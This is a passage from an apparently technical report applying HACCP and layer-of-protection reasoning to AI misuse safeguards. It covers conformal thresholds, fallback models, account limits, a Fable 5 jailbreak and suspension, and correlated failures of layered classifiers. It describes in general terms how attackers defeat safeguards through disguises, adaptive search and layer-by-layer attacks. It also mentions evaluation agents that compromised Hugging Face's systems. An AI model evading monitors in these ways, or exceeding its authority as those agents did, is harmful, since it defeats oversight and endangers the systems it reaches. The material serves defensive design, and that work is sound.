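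### Thresholds with a guarantee

Conformal risk control, a statistical method, lets operators return to the order preferred in HACCP. They first choose the highest acceptable miss rate, then use the method to find a threshold that keeps the miss rate within that limit. *Conformal Risk Control* (Angelopoulos, Bates and colleagues, 2022) proves the guarantee for any measure of error that has an upper bound and never rises as the setting gets stricter. A miss rate qualifies because lowering a threshold can't make a classifier miss more.

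The operator needs $n$ harmful examples that played no part in training the classifier. If the classifier misses $m$ of them at a given threshold, and the target miss rate is $\alpha$, the threshold is acceptable when

$$\frac{m+1}{n+1} \le \alpha$$

The operator picks the highest acceptable threshold because it causes the fewest false alarms. With 199 example attacks and a target of 5%, the classifier can miss up to 9, since (9 + 1)/(199 + 1) is exactly 5%. The 1 added to the 9 counts the next, unseen attack as a miss. With fewer than 19 examples, the classifier can meet a 5% target only by flagging everything.

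The proof needs no assumption about how the scores are distributed. If we rank the next harmful request and the 199 examples by score, and nothing distinguishes the new request from the others, it is equally likely to have any of the 200 ranks. The classifier misses it only if it is among the 10 lowest, which has a probability of 10/200.

The guarantee holds on average over many possible sets of examples. With 199 examples and a 5% target, the true miss rate would typically be between 3.5% and 6.5%. Angelopoulos and colleagues tested the method on a model that outlines polyps in medical images, with a target of missing at most 10% of the polyp area. Over 1,000 random splits of the data, the model missed an average of 9.87%, with a standard deviation of 1.14 percentage points.

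*Conf-Guard* (Zhang, Hwang and Loaiza-Ganem, 2026) applies the idea to attacks that build up over several turns of a conversation. The system updates a score at each turn and ends the conversation when the score crosses the threshold. It calibrates the threshold on malicious conversations only, to guarantee that at least a chosen share of them will end before the user sees anything unsafe. A guarantee that 95% of all conversations will be safe is worthless when one in 100,000 is malicious, because a system that never intervened would meet it.

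The method controls misses but leaves false alarms to the quality of the classifier, so a system could also meet that guarantee by ending every conversation before it starts. *ConformalGuard* (Bista, Jadhav and colleagues, 2026) did the reverse for phishing emails, guaranteeing a false positive rate of at most 1% and leaving misses uncontrolled. With Claude Sonnet 4 as the classifier, a threshold chosen in the ordinary way flagged 4.0% of legitimate emails. The conformal threshold flagged 0.8%, but it raised the miss rate from 6.2% to 12.5%.

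One cause was that Claude, when asked for a probability, gave only 11 different values. Moving a threshold changes the results only when it crosses one of those values, so the smallest possible adjustment is large. GPT-4o gave ten values, and its miss rate rose from 11% to 44%. Teams that ask a general-purpose model for a harm score may therefore be unable to make small adjustments to the threshold.

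One threshold can't guarantee both the miss rate and the false alarm rate. If a 5% miss rate brings too many false alarms, the team needs a better classifier or a different product. The basic method also doesn't suit steering, because stronger steering sometimes makes answers worse. *Conformal Risk Control for Non-Monotonic Losses* (Angelopoulos, 2026) extends the guarantees to errors that can rise as well as fall, and to several settings at once, which might eventually help teams choose a steering strength.

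### Why attackers break the guarantee

The guarantee depends on exchangeability, the assumption that shuffling the calibration examples and the new case would make no statistical difference. Zhang and colleagues point out that this assumption is weaker than it sounds, because an attacker may change tactics between messages as long as whole conversations are exchangeable. If a company picks attackers at random from a pool to produce the calibration data, the guarantee holds for the next attacker from that pool.

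Real attacks do not come from the same pool as the calibration set. Attackers start after the company has set the threshold, see which attempts fail and tell each other what works. Suppose a classifier misses 5% of the attacks in the calibration set, and attackers find a disguise that gets past it 42% of the time. If half of them adopt it, the overall miss rate rises to about 24%, even though the threshold and the calibration were both correct.

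Theory is little help with changes this large. Bista and colleagues note that if the new data differ from the calibration data by a distance $\varepsilon$, the bound on the error rate grows from $\alpha$ to $\alpha + \varepsilon$. Here $\varepsilon$ is the largest difference between the probabilities that the two distributions give to the same event. The same reasoning applies to missed attacks, so if half the attackers switch to a method that never appeared in the calibration data, $\varepsilon$ is 0.5, and a guarantee of missing at most 5% of attacks weakens to at most 55%. Some conformal methods correct for change by giving more weight to the calibration examples that most resemble current traffic, but that fails when no example resembles the new attack.

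Experiments on tool calls suggest that whether a threshold still holds after a change depends on the kind of change. *Beyond Aggregate Risk* (2026) tested *role-stratified* thresholds, which differ for each field of a command. Calibrated on three sets of tools and tested on a fourth, they stayed within a 2% risk budget in all 24 conditions without adjustment. But one detector relied on the attacker's exact wording and did worse than chance when that wording was removed. A threshold left unchanged then exceeded its budget, with an average violation rate of 4.8% and a worst case of 60%. Recalibrated role-stratified thresholds stayed within the budget.

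For accidental hazards, such as the mistaken deletion of customer data, no one is trying to get past the threshold, and a conformal guarantee could hold for as long as the model and its work stay much the same. Bista and colleagues recommend recalibrating after every update to the classifier. For deliberate misuse, the team also needs to recalibrate whenever a new kind of attack appears, which requires noticing the attack first. The team can add two rows to the table of critical limits, one for the date of the last calibration and one for the miss rate on attacks collected since then.

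## Corrective actions when a control fires or fails

When an output classifier flags a dangerous answer, it is working, and the service only has to decide what to give the user instead. If the classifier breaks, or if attackers get past it more often than the critical limit allows, that is a deviation, and everything it has let through since it last passed a check is suspect. Software has to handle most flags because thousands arrive each day, while deviations are rarer and need people. Codex Alimentarius requires each critical control point to have a written response prepared in advance and a designated person with the authority to carry it out.

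### Responses to a flagged request

Suppose the network administrator asks for a script that tests her login server, and the classifier flags the answer. The service could respond in any of these ways.

| Response | What it prevents | Cost to a harmless user | What a misuser learns |
|---|---|---|---|
| Refuse | Release of the flagged answer | No answer | This wording failed |
| Fall back to a weaker model | Help beyond the weaker model's ability | A worse answer | This wording failed, if there is a notice |
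| Generate another answer | Harm that appeared by chance in one draft | A short delay | Little |
| Hold for human review | Release before someone has looked | A wait of minutes to days | Little until the decision |
| Limit or ban the account | More attempts from that account | Loss of some or all of the service | How many flags an account can survive |

A refusal takes the provider almost no effort, but a misuser who is refused knows to try different wording. In one internal test, Anthropic gave an automated attacker 400 turns to complete a short hacking task and let it restart or rewind whenever a safeguard blocked it. A patient person can do much the same by hand, so refusals work better when the provider also limits accounts. If the service closes an account after five flags, an attacker who needs 400 blocked attempts uses up 80 accounts. Hiding the response, as Anthropic briefly did with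 Fable 5, gives attackers less feedback but misleads harmless users.

Generating a new answer after a classifier flags the first works better when the model produced harmful text by accident than when an attacker caused it. Suppose the classifier misses 10% of harmful answers and never flags harmless ones. If an ambiguous request leads the model to write something harmful half the time, a service that refuses after a flag releases a harmful answer 5% of the time. A service that keeps generating until an answer passes releases one about 9% of the time, because each new harmful draft is another chance for the classifier to miss. If a jailbreak makes every draft harmful, allowing one retry raises the chance of releasing a harmful answer from 10% to 19%, and allowing unlimited retries raises it to 100%.

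Human review is too slow for conversation, and at three minutes each, 5,000 false flags a day would take staff 250 hours a day to read. Review makes more sense for rare, irreversible commands. OpenAI runs a monitor on its Astra models that can pause a task when the agent seems to exceed its authority. According to OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026), users of ChatGPT or the company's coding agent may then be asked to review the action, while a task in the developer interface stops. The user is well placed to catch a mistaken deletion of customer data because she knows which server is which, but her approval is no safeguard if she is planning a break-in herself.

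### Falling back to a weaker model

When Anthropic launched Claude Fable 5, its main response to flagged requests was to fall back to another model. If the classifiers flagged a request about cybersecurity, biology or chemistry, or an apparent attempt to copy the model's abilities into a rival, Claude Opus 4.8 answered instead and the user saw a notice. Anthropic reported that, in early data, more than 95% of sessions involved no fallback.

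If each session had 20 requests and flags were independent, one fallback in every 20 sessions would mean that the classifiers flagged roughly one request in 400. The average also covers very different users. An advertising copywriter may never see a fallback, while a network administrator could see several a day.

Sending flagged requests to a weaker fallback model is only as safe as that model. Anthropic found that its classifiers kept Fable 5 from making any progress on a set of hacking tests, but the tests blocked flagged requests instead of passing them to Opus 4.8, so the result leaves out any help Opus 4.8 would have given. By August, Anthropic was sending flagged biology requests to a newer model, Claude Opus 5. Each time a provider upgrades the fallback model, it has to check again that the new model can safely handle flagged requests.

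OpenAI used a similar method in the spring of 2026. *Codex CLI Cyber Safety* (2026) describes how the company's coding agent, Codex (unrelated to the food code), sent high-risk requests to GPT-5.2, a model with weaker hacking skills, and notified the user. With some GPT-5.6 models, OpenAI instead held the answer while another automated check ran. Users who didn't want to wait could retry with a faster, less capable model, but the service wouldn't switch them without telling them. The administrator waits longer but gets the stronger model's answer if it passes the check.

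If a permitted request fails the check, OpenAI's *Additional safety checks for biological and cybersecurity requests* advises the user to narrow it and focus on a defensive outcome. This advice helps the administrator, but someone who intends misuse can read it too.

### Restricting accounts and trusting some of them

Several flags on one account are stronger evidence than a single flag. After many risky requests, OpenAI may temporarily run its extra checks on everything the account sends, whatever the subject. Astra also refuses a wider range of security requests from accounts that OpenAI considers higher risk.

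Such rules can be hard on professionals. Suppose a service flags 1% of the administrator's harmless requests, and she sends 200 a week. If the flags were independent, a rule that restricts accounts after two flags in a week would restrict hers in 59% of weeks, and a rule that waits for five would restrict it in 5%. In practice her flags would cluster, because she might spend a whole week on the same kind of task, so even the five-flag rule would probably restrict her account more often than that.

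The provider also has to know whom to restrict. OpenAI's *Cybersecurity checks* sets out the rules for specialised security models in the developer interface. If a customer company sends a separate identifier for each of its users, OpenAI can suspend a single user after human review and warnings. Without identifiers, it may suspend the whole company. Customers can appeal if they need access back before the seven-day period ends.

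OpenAI also approves some users in advance for fewer refusals, through a programme called Daybreak. OpenAI said in late November 2026 that individuals and organisations could apply for the Blue tier, which covers defensive work such as malware analysis and code review. The Red tier, for authorised break-in tests and vulnerability research, was generally open only to approved organisations. Individuals have to meet identity and security-key requirements, according to OpenAI's *Trusted Access for Cyber common issues and troubleshooting*. These requirements are sensible because a stolen account with fewer refusals would be valuable to an intruder.

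A self-employed administrator with Blue access gets fewer refusals from GPT-6 Sol but not from the newer GPT-6.2 Astra, which requires Red access. Approval doesn't remove every refusal. When the tiers began in August, Infosecurity Magazine's *OpenAI Launches Two-Tier Security Access Program Alongside GPT 5.6 Cyber* reported that GPT-5.6 Sol would still decline some requests from Blue users, such as break-in tests on live systems. GPT-5.6 Cyber, reserved for Red users, completed 95% of a set of sensitive requests.

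Trusted access gives the provider evidence about the user that no classifier can get from a prompt. But OpenAI approves a person or an organisation, and an approved person could still run the script against someone else's server, so the provider still needs to monitor trusted accounts. OpenAI forbids such use and keeps its other safeguards on.

### When the classifier is down

After a deviation, a food company has to regain control, separate the affected product, decide what to do with it, find the cause and prevent a repeat. For an AI service, regaining control starts with choosing whether to stop (fail closed) or continue unchecked (fail open).

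A command should normally not run if it can't be reviewed. OpenAI tells developers whose agents can take sensitive security actions to "fail closed when review is unavailable".

The choice is harder for text. At ten million requests a day, failing closed for an hour refuses about 417,000 requests, nearly all of them harmless. If 100 harmful requests a day reach the classifier, failing open for an hour releases about four harmful answers. The team in the earlier examples accepts ten misses a day, and a classifier with a 5% miss rate already misses five. An outage would use up the other five in about an hour and a quarter, or sooner if attackers noticed and sent more requests.

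A service can avoid both extremes by sending all conversations to the fallback model until the classifier is working again. It could also lower the threshold on the input filter, but only if the team has already tested that setting, because the effect of an untested threshold is unknown.

### Searching the logs

How much output is suspect depends on how often the team checks the control. When monitoring is continuous, Codex Alimentarius treats whatever the plant was producing at the moment of the deviation as potentially unsafe. With periodic checks, the company has to work out what else the deviation may have affected. If the coding assistant's team runs its planted cases every six hours and the noon run fails, the output from about 2.5 million requests since 6 a.m. is suspect.

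The team can search those requests only if it kept them. Anthropic requires 30-day retention of all traffic to Fable 5 and models of similar or higher capability, including traffic through third-party clouds. It wants the data to defend against new jailbreaks and attacks spread over many requests, and to find false positives. The company doesn't train models on the data, logs every time a person looks at it, and deletes it after 30 days in almost all cases. Even so, businesses with confidential material have to accept retention to use these models. Deleting the data after 30 days also limits what a search can find, because by the end of a six-week attack the logs from its first 12 days are gone.

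The team can use the logs to run a repaired classifier over all 2.5 million of the morning's requests, about 25 of which would be harmful. A classifier with a 5% miss rate and a 0.05% false positive rate would flag about 24 of the harmful requests along with 1,250 harmless ones, few enough for people to read.

Shortly after Fable 5's launch, a jailbreaker known as Pliny the Liberator claimed to have got past its restrictions. According to SecurityWeek's *Anthropic Disputes Fable 5 AI Jailbreak*, Anthropic reviewed recent usage and found no evidence that anyone had bypassed the safeguards to get dangerous content. The company also said that some of the published outputs hadn't come from Fable 5 and that the rest contained only general information from public sources. A classifier that missed an attack will miss it again when used to search past usage, so staff have to look for the newly reported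 technique itself or use a slower, more capable model.

### Why there is no recall

Food that may be unsafe can be reprocessed, diverted to another use or destroyed. A service has similar options for text it is still holding. It can check the text again, replace it with the fallback model's answer or delete it. None of these works after release. Recalling canned soup protects people because they can't eat the cans they return, but a user who has copied a script still has it, can share any number of perfect copies, and may have learned enough to write another. Deleting the conversation from the provider's servers doesn't remove those copies, and it destroys the provider's evidence.

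When a control fails and the assistant reveals harmful information, the provider can sometimes make that information less useful. If the assistant has revealed a previously unknown flaw in login software, the provider can tell the software's maker, and a patch will protect every server that installs it. The provider can also warn a likely target. No patch exists for instructions for making a biological weapon, which is one reason to tolerate more false alarms from the controls that block them.

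Codex Alimentarius also says that when a company recalls a product because of an immediate health risk, it should evaluate other products made under similar conditions. An AI provider should likewise test a newly reported jailbreak on its other models and through every route users take to reach them.

### Finding the cause

Knowing the cause can change how much output is suspect. If the planted cases failed at noon because of a configuration change at 9:40, the team has to search just under a million requests instead of 2.5 million. If the same change also affected a second route that nobody had tested, the number goes up. The cause also determines the repair. In Anthropic's early red-teaming, a software error let up to 128 tokens through after the classifier flagged an answer. Retraining the classifier would not have fixed this, because it had flagged the answers correctly.

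To prevent a repeat, the team should add every successful attack to its planted cases. OpenAI does this with regression tests, which check that each new release still resists the jailbreaks found in earlier testing.

OpenAI went through a fuller version of the sequence in 2026, after AI agents running one of its security evaluations compromised systems belonging to Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. OpenAI paused some training for two weeks while it improved isolation, network controls and monitoring. It held back certain larger training runs for longer and restarted one on 28 August, once new safety requirements were in place. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) adds that the company paused internal work with Astra models that lacked the required safeguards until those safeguards were in place. These pauses affected OpenAI's own staff, whereas stopping a public service also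 takes it away from customers who did nothing wrong.

### Nineteen days without Fable 5

The US government learned of the Amazon researchers' report on bypassing Fable 5's safeguards and, on 12 June 2026, three days after the launch, imposed export controls on Fable 5 and Mythos 5. Mythos 5 was a version of the same model with fewer safeguards that only selected security partners could use.

The order required Anthropic to restrict access by foreign nationals, including those inside the United States. It took effect immediately, and Anthropic had no reliable way to check nationality in real time, so it suspended both models for everyone. Nationality was also a poor measure of risk, since the restriction didn't cover American criminals.

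Anthropic then reviewed the evidence with the government and Amazon, and trained the new classifier, which blocks the reported technique in over 99% of cases. Anthropic says that in the remaining cases the model may give information too vague to help an attacker. On 26 June the government approved the return of Mythos 5 to some American organisations. It lifted the controls on Fable 5 on 30 June, and the model returned on 1 July with more false alarms in routine coding and debugging. Search Engine Journal's *Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 Is Back With New Usage Limits And Safeguards* quotes the commerce secretary, Howard Lutnick, as saying officials had worked with the company to "analyze and approve Fable 5".

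These events followed roughly the sequence that Codex Alimentarius recommends, but a government order started them, not a written plan. Anthropic considered the bypass minor, so it probably wouldn't have suspended the model without the order. A plan would have specified which kinds of bypass stop the service, who decides, and what evidence allows a restart. Customers could then have judged in advance how likely they were to lose the model and for how long.

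The 99% figure covers only the technique in the report, and a full search for the cause would also test related techniques. Four weeks after the return, some independent evidence came from the nonprofit FAR.AI, which had measured how much it cost to make four models reliably assist with chemical, biological or cyber attacks. *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard* (2026) reports that the safeguards of Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol withstood the test, whereas defeating those of Grok 4.5 or Gemini 3.1 Pro cost less than $300 per model. This suggests that the repaired safeguards are strong, but it can't show how the June version would have performed.

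### How serious was the bypass?

Anthropic argues that the bypass gave attackers nothing new, because weaker models found the same vulnerabilities and even the small Claude Haiku 4.5 could reproduce the exploit. It also says that researchers at the Commerce Department's Center for AI Standards and Innovation tested the old and new safeguards and agreed that they were extraordinarily strong.

The comparison is good evidence about the code that Fable 5 produced but weaker evidence about the technique, because ordinary models could also find those vulnerabilities. On harder software, where only Fable 5 could succeed, the same prompting might have worked, or the classifiers might have stopped it. Anthropic believes that the technique reached only its safety margin, but checking this would require tests on flaws that weaker models can't find.

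A dairy that finds its pasteuriser running too cool holds the milk, even if the milk later proves harmless, because the control has failed. By the same reasoning, a short halt on 12 June was defensible because nobody outside a small group could know then how far the technique reached. A suspension of nearly three weeks is harder to justify on the published evidence, especially since the service could have sent all security requests to Opus 4.8 and kept Fable 5 running for everything else.

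### Grading jailbreaks by severity

Anthropic concluded from the episode that developers and governments need a common way to judge jailbreaks. It began drafting the Cyber Jailbreak Severity (CJS) scale with Amazon, Microsoft, Google and other partners. The draft has four axes and five levels, from CJS-0 (none) to CJS-4 (critical). Resilient Cyber's *Do We Need a CVSS for AI Jailbreaks?* traces the idea to the Common Vulnerability Scoring System (CVSS), which rates software flaws.

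| Axis | Low score | High score |
|---|---|---|
| Capability gain | Existing tools can do the same | Experts work significantly faster, with severe consequences |
| Breadth | Works on a single vulnerability | Works on many targets or kinds of attack |
| Ease of weaponisation | Needs skilled prompting and many retries | Works on the first or second try |
| Discoverability | Takes months of specialist work, or a trusted reporter keeps it secret | Already public |

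The assessor adds the four scores to get a provisional level. Each level is meant to be several times more serious than the one below. Anthropic allows assessors to raise the provisional level but not lower it. They might raise it, for instance, if a narrow technique has revealed a critical flaw in widely used software, or if no quick repair exists.

If the capability gain is zero, scoring stops and the finding is rated CJS-0, the lowest rating. On Anthropic's account, the bypass that Amazon researchers reported, which took Fable 5 offline for 19 days, would probably be rated CJS-0. Anthropic has an interest in that result, although Amazon is one of its partners in drafting the scale.

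Adding the scores can also give a well-known, easy trick that helps attackers slightly the same total as a secret, difficult one that gives them expert abilities, even though the secret one could do far more damage. The power to raise a level is meant for such cases, but someone has to choose to use it. The discoverability score can jump from zero to the maximum on the day someone posts a previously secret technique online, so the developer should prepare for the higher rating from the start.

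OpenAI said in September that it was helping to define a common scale. Ferreira (2026) reports in *New framework grades AI jailbreaks across capability gains* that in November the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, proposed a CVSS-style system that grades jailbreaks by capability gains, scope and ease of deployment.

A severity level leads to corrective action only when it comes with a response and a deadline. Anthropic has promised to start deploying preliminary mitigations for the most severe class as soon as it confirms the severity, and it is setting up round-the-clock monitoring of the main channels for jailbreak reports. It has given no deadlines for the lower levels. A plan for the coding assistant could set them as follows, with illustrative times.

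| Level | Response | Deadline |
|---|---|---|
| CJS-0 | Add the technique to the planted cases | Next scheduled update |
| CJS-1 | Retrain the classifier on the technique | Two weeks |
| CJS-2 | Retrain, and search the logs for earlier use | One week |
| CJS-3 | Lower the threshold for the affected category, then search and retrain | One day |
| CJS-4 | Send the whole category to the fallback model, or suspend the main model if that fails | One hour |

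Deadlines would address part of a complaint from outside researchers. Gleave and his co-authors write in *AI Jailbreak Disclosure Is Broken. Here’s How to Fix It* that developers listen to reports but dispute their severity, set their own timetables for repairs and don't guarantee that they will act. Gleave leads FAR.AI, which tests models for many of these developers. A published table of deadlines would let a researcher see when a repair was overdue, but if the developer alone assigns the severity level, it can avoid the one-hour deadline by scoring the jailbreak as CJS-1.

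## How layers combine and how they fail together

The coding assistant's team expects an input filter and an output classifier that each miss 10% of attacks to miss only 1% together, which would cut 1,000 attacks a day to the 10 it accepts. That expectation rests on the usual argument for layered defence:

1. Each layer misses some share of attacks.
2. The misses are independent, so an attack that gets past one layer is no more likely than any other to get past the next.
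3. The share that gets past every layer is therefore the product of the separate miss rates.

*Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) sets out this arithmetic and criticizes people who recommend layers for seldom working out how much each one adds. The *International AI Safety Report* (2025) suggests "multiple independent and overlapping layers" so that if one fails, others still work. Any one layer can fail, since every classifier and probe in the earlier sections misses some attacks. *AI Alignment Strategies from a Risk Perspective* (2025) also prefers several layers to one technique that has to be perfect, but it raises the question of whether safety techniques share failure modes. If they do, multiplying the layers' miss rates underestimates how often an attack gets past all of them.

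### What correlation does to the product

Suppose two layers with miss rates $p_1$ and $p_2$ see the same requests, and their misses have a correlation of $\rho$. Alotaibi and Ahmed (2026), in *How Diverse Are Layered Safeguards?*, give the exact share of attacks that both layers miss:

$$p_1p_2+\rho\sqrt{p_1(1-p_1)\,p_2(1-p_2)}$$

If two layers each miss 10% of attacks and their misses are uncorrelated, 1% of attacks get past both. With a correlation of 0.3, the share rises to 0.01 + 0.3 × 0.09, or 3.7%, and the team has 37 missed attacks a day instead of 10. The second layer still misses 10% of all attacks, but it misses 37% of those that get past the first. It is worth having because it cuts missed attacks from 100 a day to 37, but the pair no longer meets the team's limit.

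Misses can be correlated even if neither layer affects the other, because some attacks are harder to recognise than others. If each layer misses 2% of plain attacks and 42% of disguised ones, and one attack in five is disguised, each layer misses 10% overall. Even if the misses are independent within each group, about 3.6% of all attacks get past both layers, nearly all of them disguised.

Software engineers encountered this problem long before language models. *Builder, Defender, Breaker* (2026) describes an experiment by Knight and Leveson, who compared programs that different people had written independently from the same specification. The programs failed on the same inputs far more often than they would have if their failures were independent. In newer research that the paper cites, a majority vote among programs from five AI models improved reliability by less than half as much as it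 would have with independent failures. Other work it cites found that models' errors become more correlated as the models become more capable. Upgrading both classifiers could therefore lower each one's miss rate but improve the pair by less than multiplying the two rates would predict.

### Measured joint misses

Yang (2026), in *Evaluate the Stack, Not the Layer*, counted how often different checks on agents' tool calls missed the same dangerous action. Yang ran 560 dangerous actions past a set of 174 text-matching rules and four language models acting as judges. The table compares two pairs of these checks.

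| Pair | Missed by each alone | Missed by both, if independent | Missed by both, measured |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two language-model judges | 10.5% and 10.5% | 1.1% | 5.2% |
| Rules and one judge | 13.4% and 10.5% | 1.4% | 1.3% |

Yang also converts each result into the number of independent layers that would give the same joint miss rate. If $P$ is the joint miss rate and $g$ is the geometric mean of the separate rates, that number is $\ln P/\ln g$. For the two judges it is about 1.3, so the second judge added roughly a third of an independent layer. The number was between 1.2 and 1.6 for pairs of judges, and between 1.8 and 2.1 for the rules combined with any one judge. Choosing judges from different companies made little difference.

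The rules and the judge in the table shared only seven misses, too few to prove that they fail independently, and Yang claims only to have found no dependence. The results also depend on whether a judge's request for human review counts as a catch, as it does in the table. When Yang counted these requests as misses, as a service with no reviewers should, one judge's miss rate rose from 1.4% to 9.8%.

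A layer's own accuracy was a poor guide to what it added. Extra rules for cloud services cut the rule set's miss rate by about a fifth, but any three of the judges together already caught everything the new rules caught. Independence isn't enough either. The rules missed 53% of actions in areas the standard rules don't cover, such as cloud identity.

OpenAI's image test, described earlier, gives a similar result for layers that check different inputs. If the two layers' misses had been independent, both layers would have missed about 20 violating images in standard mode and 56 in thinking mode. They actually missed 27 and 58. The image may be easy to judge even when the wording of the request is not.

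So a second layer seems to add more when it works from different evidence. But Yang could not establish why the judges overlapped so much. Difficult cases explained 32% to 62% of the excess overlap, depending on the method. Neither test involved an attacker who adapted to the layers.

### An attacker who searches

The formula applies to attacks drawn at random from a fixed collection, which isn't how an attacker chooses them. In the example with disguises, 3.6% of all attacks get past both layers, but an attacker who notices that disguises work and sends only disguised attacks gets through 17.6% of the time.

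An attacker also needs only one success. With a joint miss rate of 1%, 100 independent attempts have a 63% chance of producing at least one success. With a rate of 3.7%, the chance is 98%. Real attempts aren't independent, because attackers learn from each refusal, which usually helps them.

Alotaibi and Ahmed measured the difference that searching makes. They put seven safeguards around Vicuna-7B, an older open model, and tested each safeguard separately, then the whole system, against an automated attack that accounted for the safeguards it faced. One safeguard, a text classifier, did nearly all the blocking, so they also tested the system without it.

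Attacks on the six safeguards together succeeded 57% of the time, compared with 65% for the best safeguard alone. The expected rate was 47%, the share of harmful requests on which every safeguard failed when tested separately. Combining the layers helped, but less than half as much as expected. The researchers also tested four pairs of safeguards, and none did better than its stronger member alone.

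These safeguards were weak, and four of the seven hardly changed the model's response to the attack prompts. Two had perfectly correlated failures only because neither blocked anything. The exact percentages are therefore of little use for judging a modern service. But in every comparison precise enough to show a difference, the estimate from separate tests was too optimistic. Even the strong text classifier, which let through 3% of the first kind of attack, let through 19% of a second kind. Alotaibi and Ahmed also cite research in which attackers defeated a layered pipeline by breaking its layers one at a time.

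Attacking the whole pipeline is a safer way to estimate its protection. Alotaibi and Ahmed also warn that reordering the layers makes a different system, so a result for one order may not hold for another.

### Vetoes and cascades

In the examples so far, either layer could refuse a request. In a cascade, the first layer determines which requests reach the second. The table compares the two arrangements, assuming the layers' errors are independent. The first layer misses 2% of attacks and flags 10% of harmless requests, and the second misses 5% and flags 0.1%.

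| Arrangement | Attacks missed | Harmless requests refused |
|---|---|---|
| Either layer can refuse | 0.1% | 10.1% |
| First layer passes flagged requests to the second, which decides | 6.9% | 0.01% |

The cascade misses 2% of attacks at the first layer and 5% of the remaining 98% at the second, for a total of 6.9%, which is worse than either layer alone. Correlation between the layers' misses lowers this total, although it raises the miss rate of a pair of vetoes. If the second layer would also have missed every attack that the first one missed, the cascade misses only 5%.

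When a layer changes the text or the model's behaviour, the combined system can raise false alarms that no layer raises alone. Alotaibi and Ahmed ran their seven safeguards on 100 harmless prompts that resembled harmful ones. When each safeguard was tested alone, 60 of the prompts were refused by at least one. The assembled system refused 83, including 23 that no safeguard had refused alone. One safeguard added instructions to the prompt and another had the model answer several altered copies, and together they caused refusals that neither caused alone. Steering can interfere with a probe in a similar way. In the earlier example, steering the model towards refusal also raised the administrator's score.

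### Why cascades are still worth using

The main argument for cascades is cost. If 5% of traffic reaches the second layer, the provider can spend 20 times as much per case there as it could if that layer checked all traffic. Without a cascade, many services would have to run a weaker classifier on everything, and it could easily miss more than 6.9%. The first layer can also use a low threshold, because a false alarm leads to a second check rather than a refusal.

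In the final system from Cunningham and colleagues, a probe scores every exchange and sends about 5.5% of traffic to a text classifier. The system refused 0.05% of traffic, so fewer than one in a hundred escalated exchanges ended in a refusal. It used 3.5% of the compute of the older system, which had separate input and output classifiers.

For an escalated exchange, the system combines the two raw scores:

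$$z = 0.55\,z_{\text{probe}} + 0.45\,z_{\text{classifier}}$$

If the probe's score is 2 and the classifier's is −1, their weighted average is 0.65. With a decision threshold of 1, the probe alone would have flagged this exchange, but the combination doesn't. A weighted average, or ensemble, lets one layer correct the other's false alarms, which is impossible when either layer can block an exchange on its own. The ensemble can still flag an exchange when both scores are moderately high.

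Averaging helps most when the layers make different mistakes. Cunningham and colleagues compared how their monitors ranked attempted jailbreaks by suspiciousness. The probe's ranking correlated less with a text classifier's than two text classifiers' rankings did with each other. Adding the probe to a text classifier also stopped more attacks than adding a second text classifier, although the probe takes almost no compute to run.

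This is good evidence that activations contain information that the text classifiers don't use. But the correlation is calculated over whole rankings, not misses at a particular threshold, so it can't be used in the formula for joint misses. The researchers also chose the best weights for each pair on the same attacks they used to measure success. That probably matters little for the probe, because equal weights did almost as well.

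If the probe scores an attack too low to escalate, the text classifier never runs on it, so the average can't correct the miss. For about 94.5% of traffic, the probe is the only one of the two layers that runs. A team that makes such a cascade a critical control point should therefore set one critical limit on the attacks that the probe fails to escalate and another on the attacks that the whole cascade misses.

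### Gemini's two thresholds

Kramár and colleagues built a cascade in which the first layer, a probe, can also flag a prompt without calling the second. If the probe's score is at or below a lower threshold, the prompt passes. If the score is at or above an upper threshold, the system flags the prompt. For scores in between, a language model classifies the prompt.

The method for finding good thresholds starts with a cascade that sends every case to the language model. It then gradually lets the probe decide the cases with the lowest and highest scores, at each step adding cases from whichever end increases error less per language model call saved. The error can also fall, because the probe is sometimes right where the language model is wrong.

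The best combination of the probe and Gemini 2.5 Flash sent about 8% of cases to Flash. Its weighted error was lower than that of Flash alone (2.04%) or the selected probe alone (2.64%). Sending a larger share of cases to Flash made the results worse. Flash missed fewer disguised attacks than the probe, but it flagged 14.1% of short, harmless security questions, about twice the probe's share.

The error bars are wide, and those of most settings overlap. The researchers also found the best setting by trying different thresholds on the test data, which slightly favours the cascade. The saving is better established than the gain in accuracy. They estimate that a cascade could match or beat Flash alone at about a fiftieth of the cost. Like Anthropic's version, the cascade misses a disguised attack if the probe scores it as clearly harmless, because no language model then reads it.

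### The independence test in chemical plants

Chemical engineers also multiply failure rates, but they have stricter rules about when they may. In layer of protection analysis (LOPA), they multiply the frequency of an event that could start an accident by the probability that each protective layer fails when needed. If a cooling pump fails once in ten years, and two layers each fail one time in 100, the estimate is one accident in 100,000 years.

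A layer counts as independent only if neither the starting event nor any other layer can impair it, according to the American Institute of Chemical Engineers' glossary entry *Independent Protection Layer*. Two of the originators of layer of protection analysis (LOPA) co-wrote a review of its misuse, *Key Issues after 30 Years of Implementing LOPA* (Bridges, Dowell and Massello, 2026). It states that engineers can't use LOPA if the layers are not independent, and need a method such as fault tree analysis, which represents the dependence explicitly.

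One mistake is to treat a safety system with two sensors, two valves and one shared controller as two separate systems, each with its own sensor and valve. Some companies do this on paper, and the calculated failure probability falls only because the calculation leaves out the controller that both halves need. People can share a weakness too, so a layer of protection analysis (LOPA) may count a work group, such as one shift of operators, only once in a scenario. Britain's Health and Safety Laboratory (HSL, 2016) says independence is hard to demonstrate when the operator who runs a process also has to prevent accidents. A model with refusal training is in a similar position, since it both writes the answer and decides whether to refuse.

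The rule that a dependent layer gets no credit may be too strict. *Dependent, independent, and pseudo‐independent protection layers in risk analysis* (2015) calls it pessimistic, but agrees that assuming independence can be too optimistic. Yang's two judges show both errors. The share that both judges missed was 5.2%, far more than the 1.1% that independence predicts, but only half of what either missed alone. A team can avoid both errors by sending the same planted attacks through both layers and counting how many get past both. If each layer misses 10% of 1,000 planted attacks, the expected number that both miss is 10 if the layers are independent and 37 if their misses have a correlation of 0.3, a difference large enough to detect.

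LOPA also requires engineers to account for everything that can stop a layer from working. Bridges and colleagues give the example of a pressure relief valve. In several companies' studies, the valve itself failed 0.1% to 2% of the time, but 1% to 4% of the time someone had left a nearby isolation valve closed, which makes the relief valve useless. The committee that reviewed these studies told engineers to assume a 10% failure rate for such valves until a site could show it did better.

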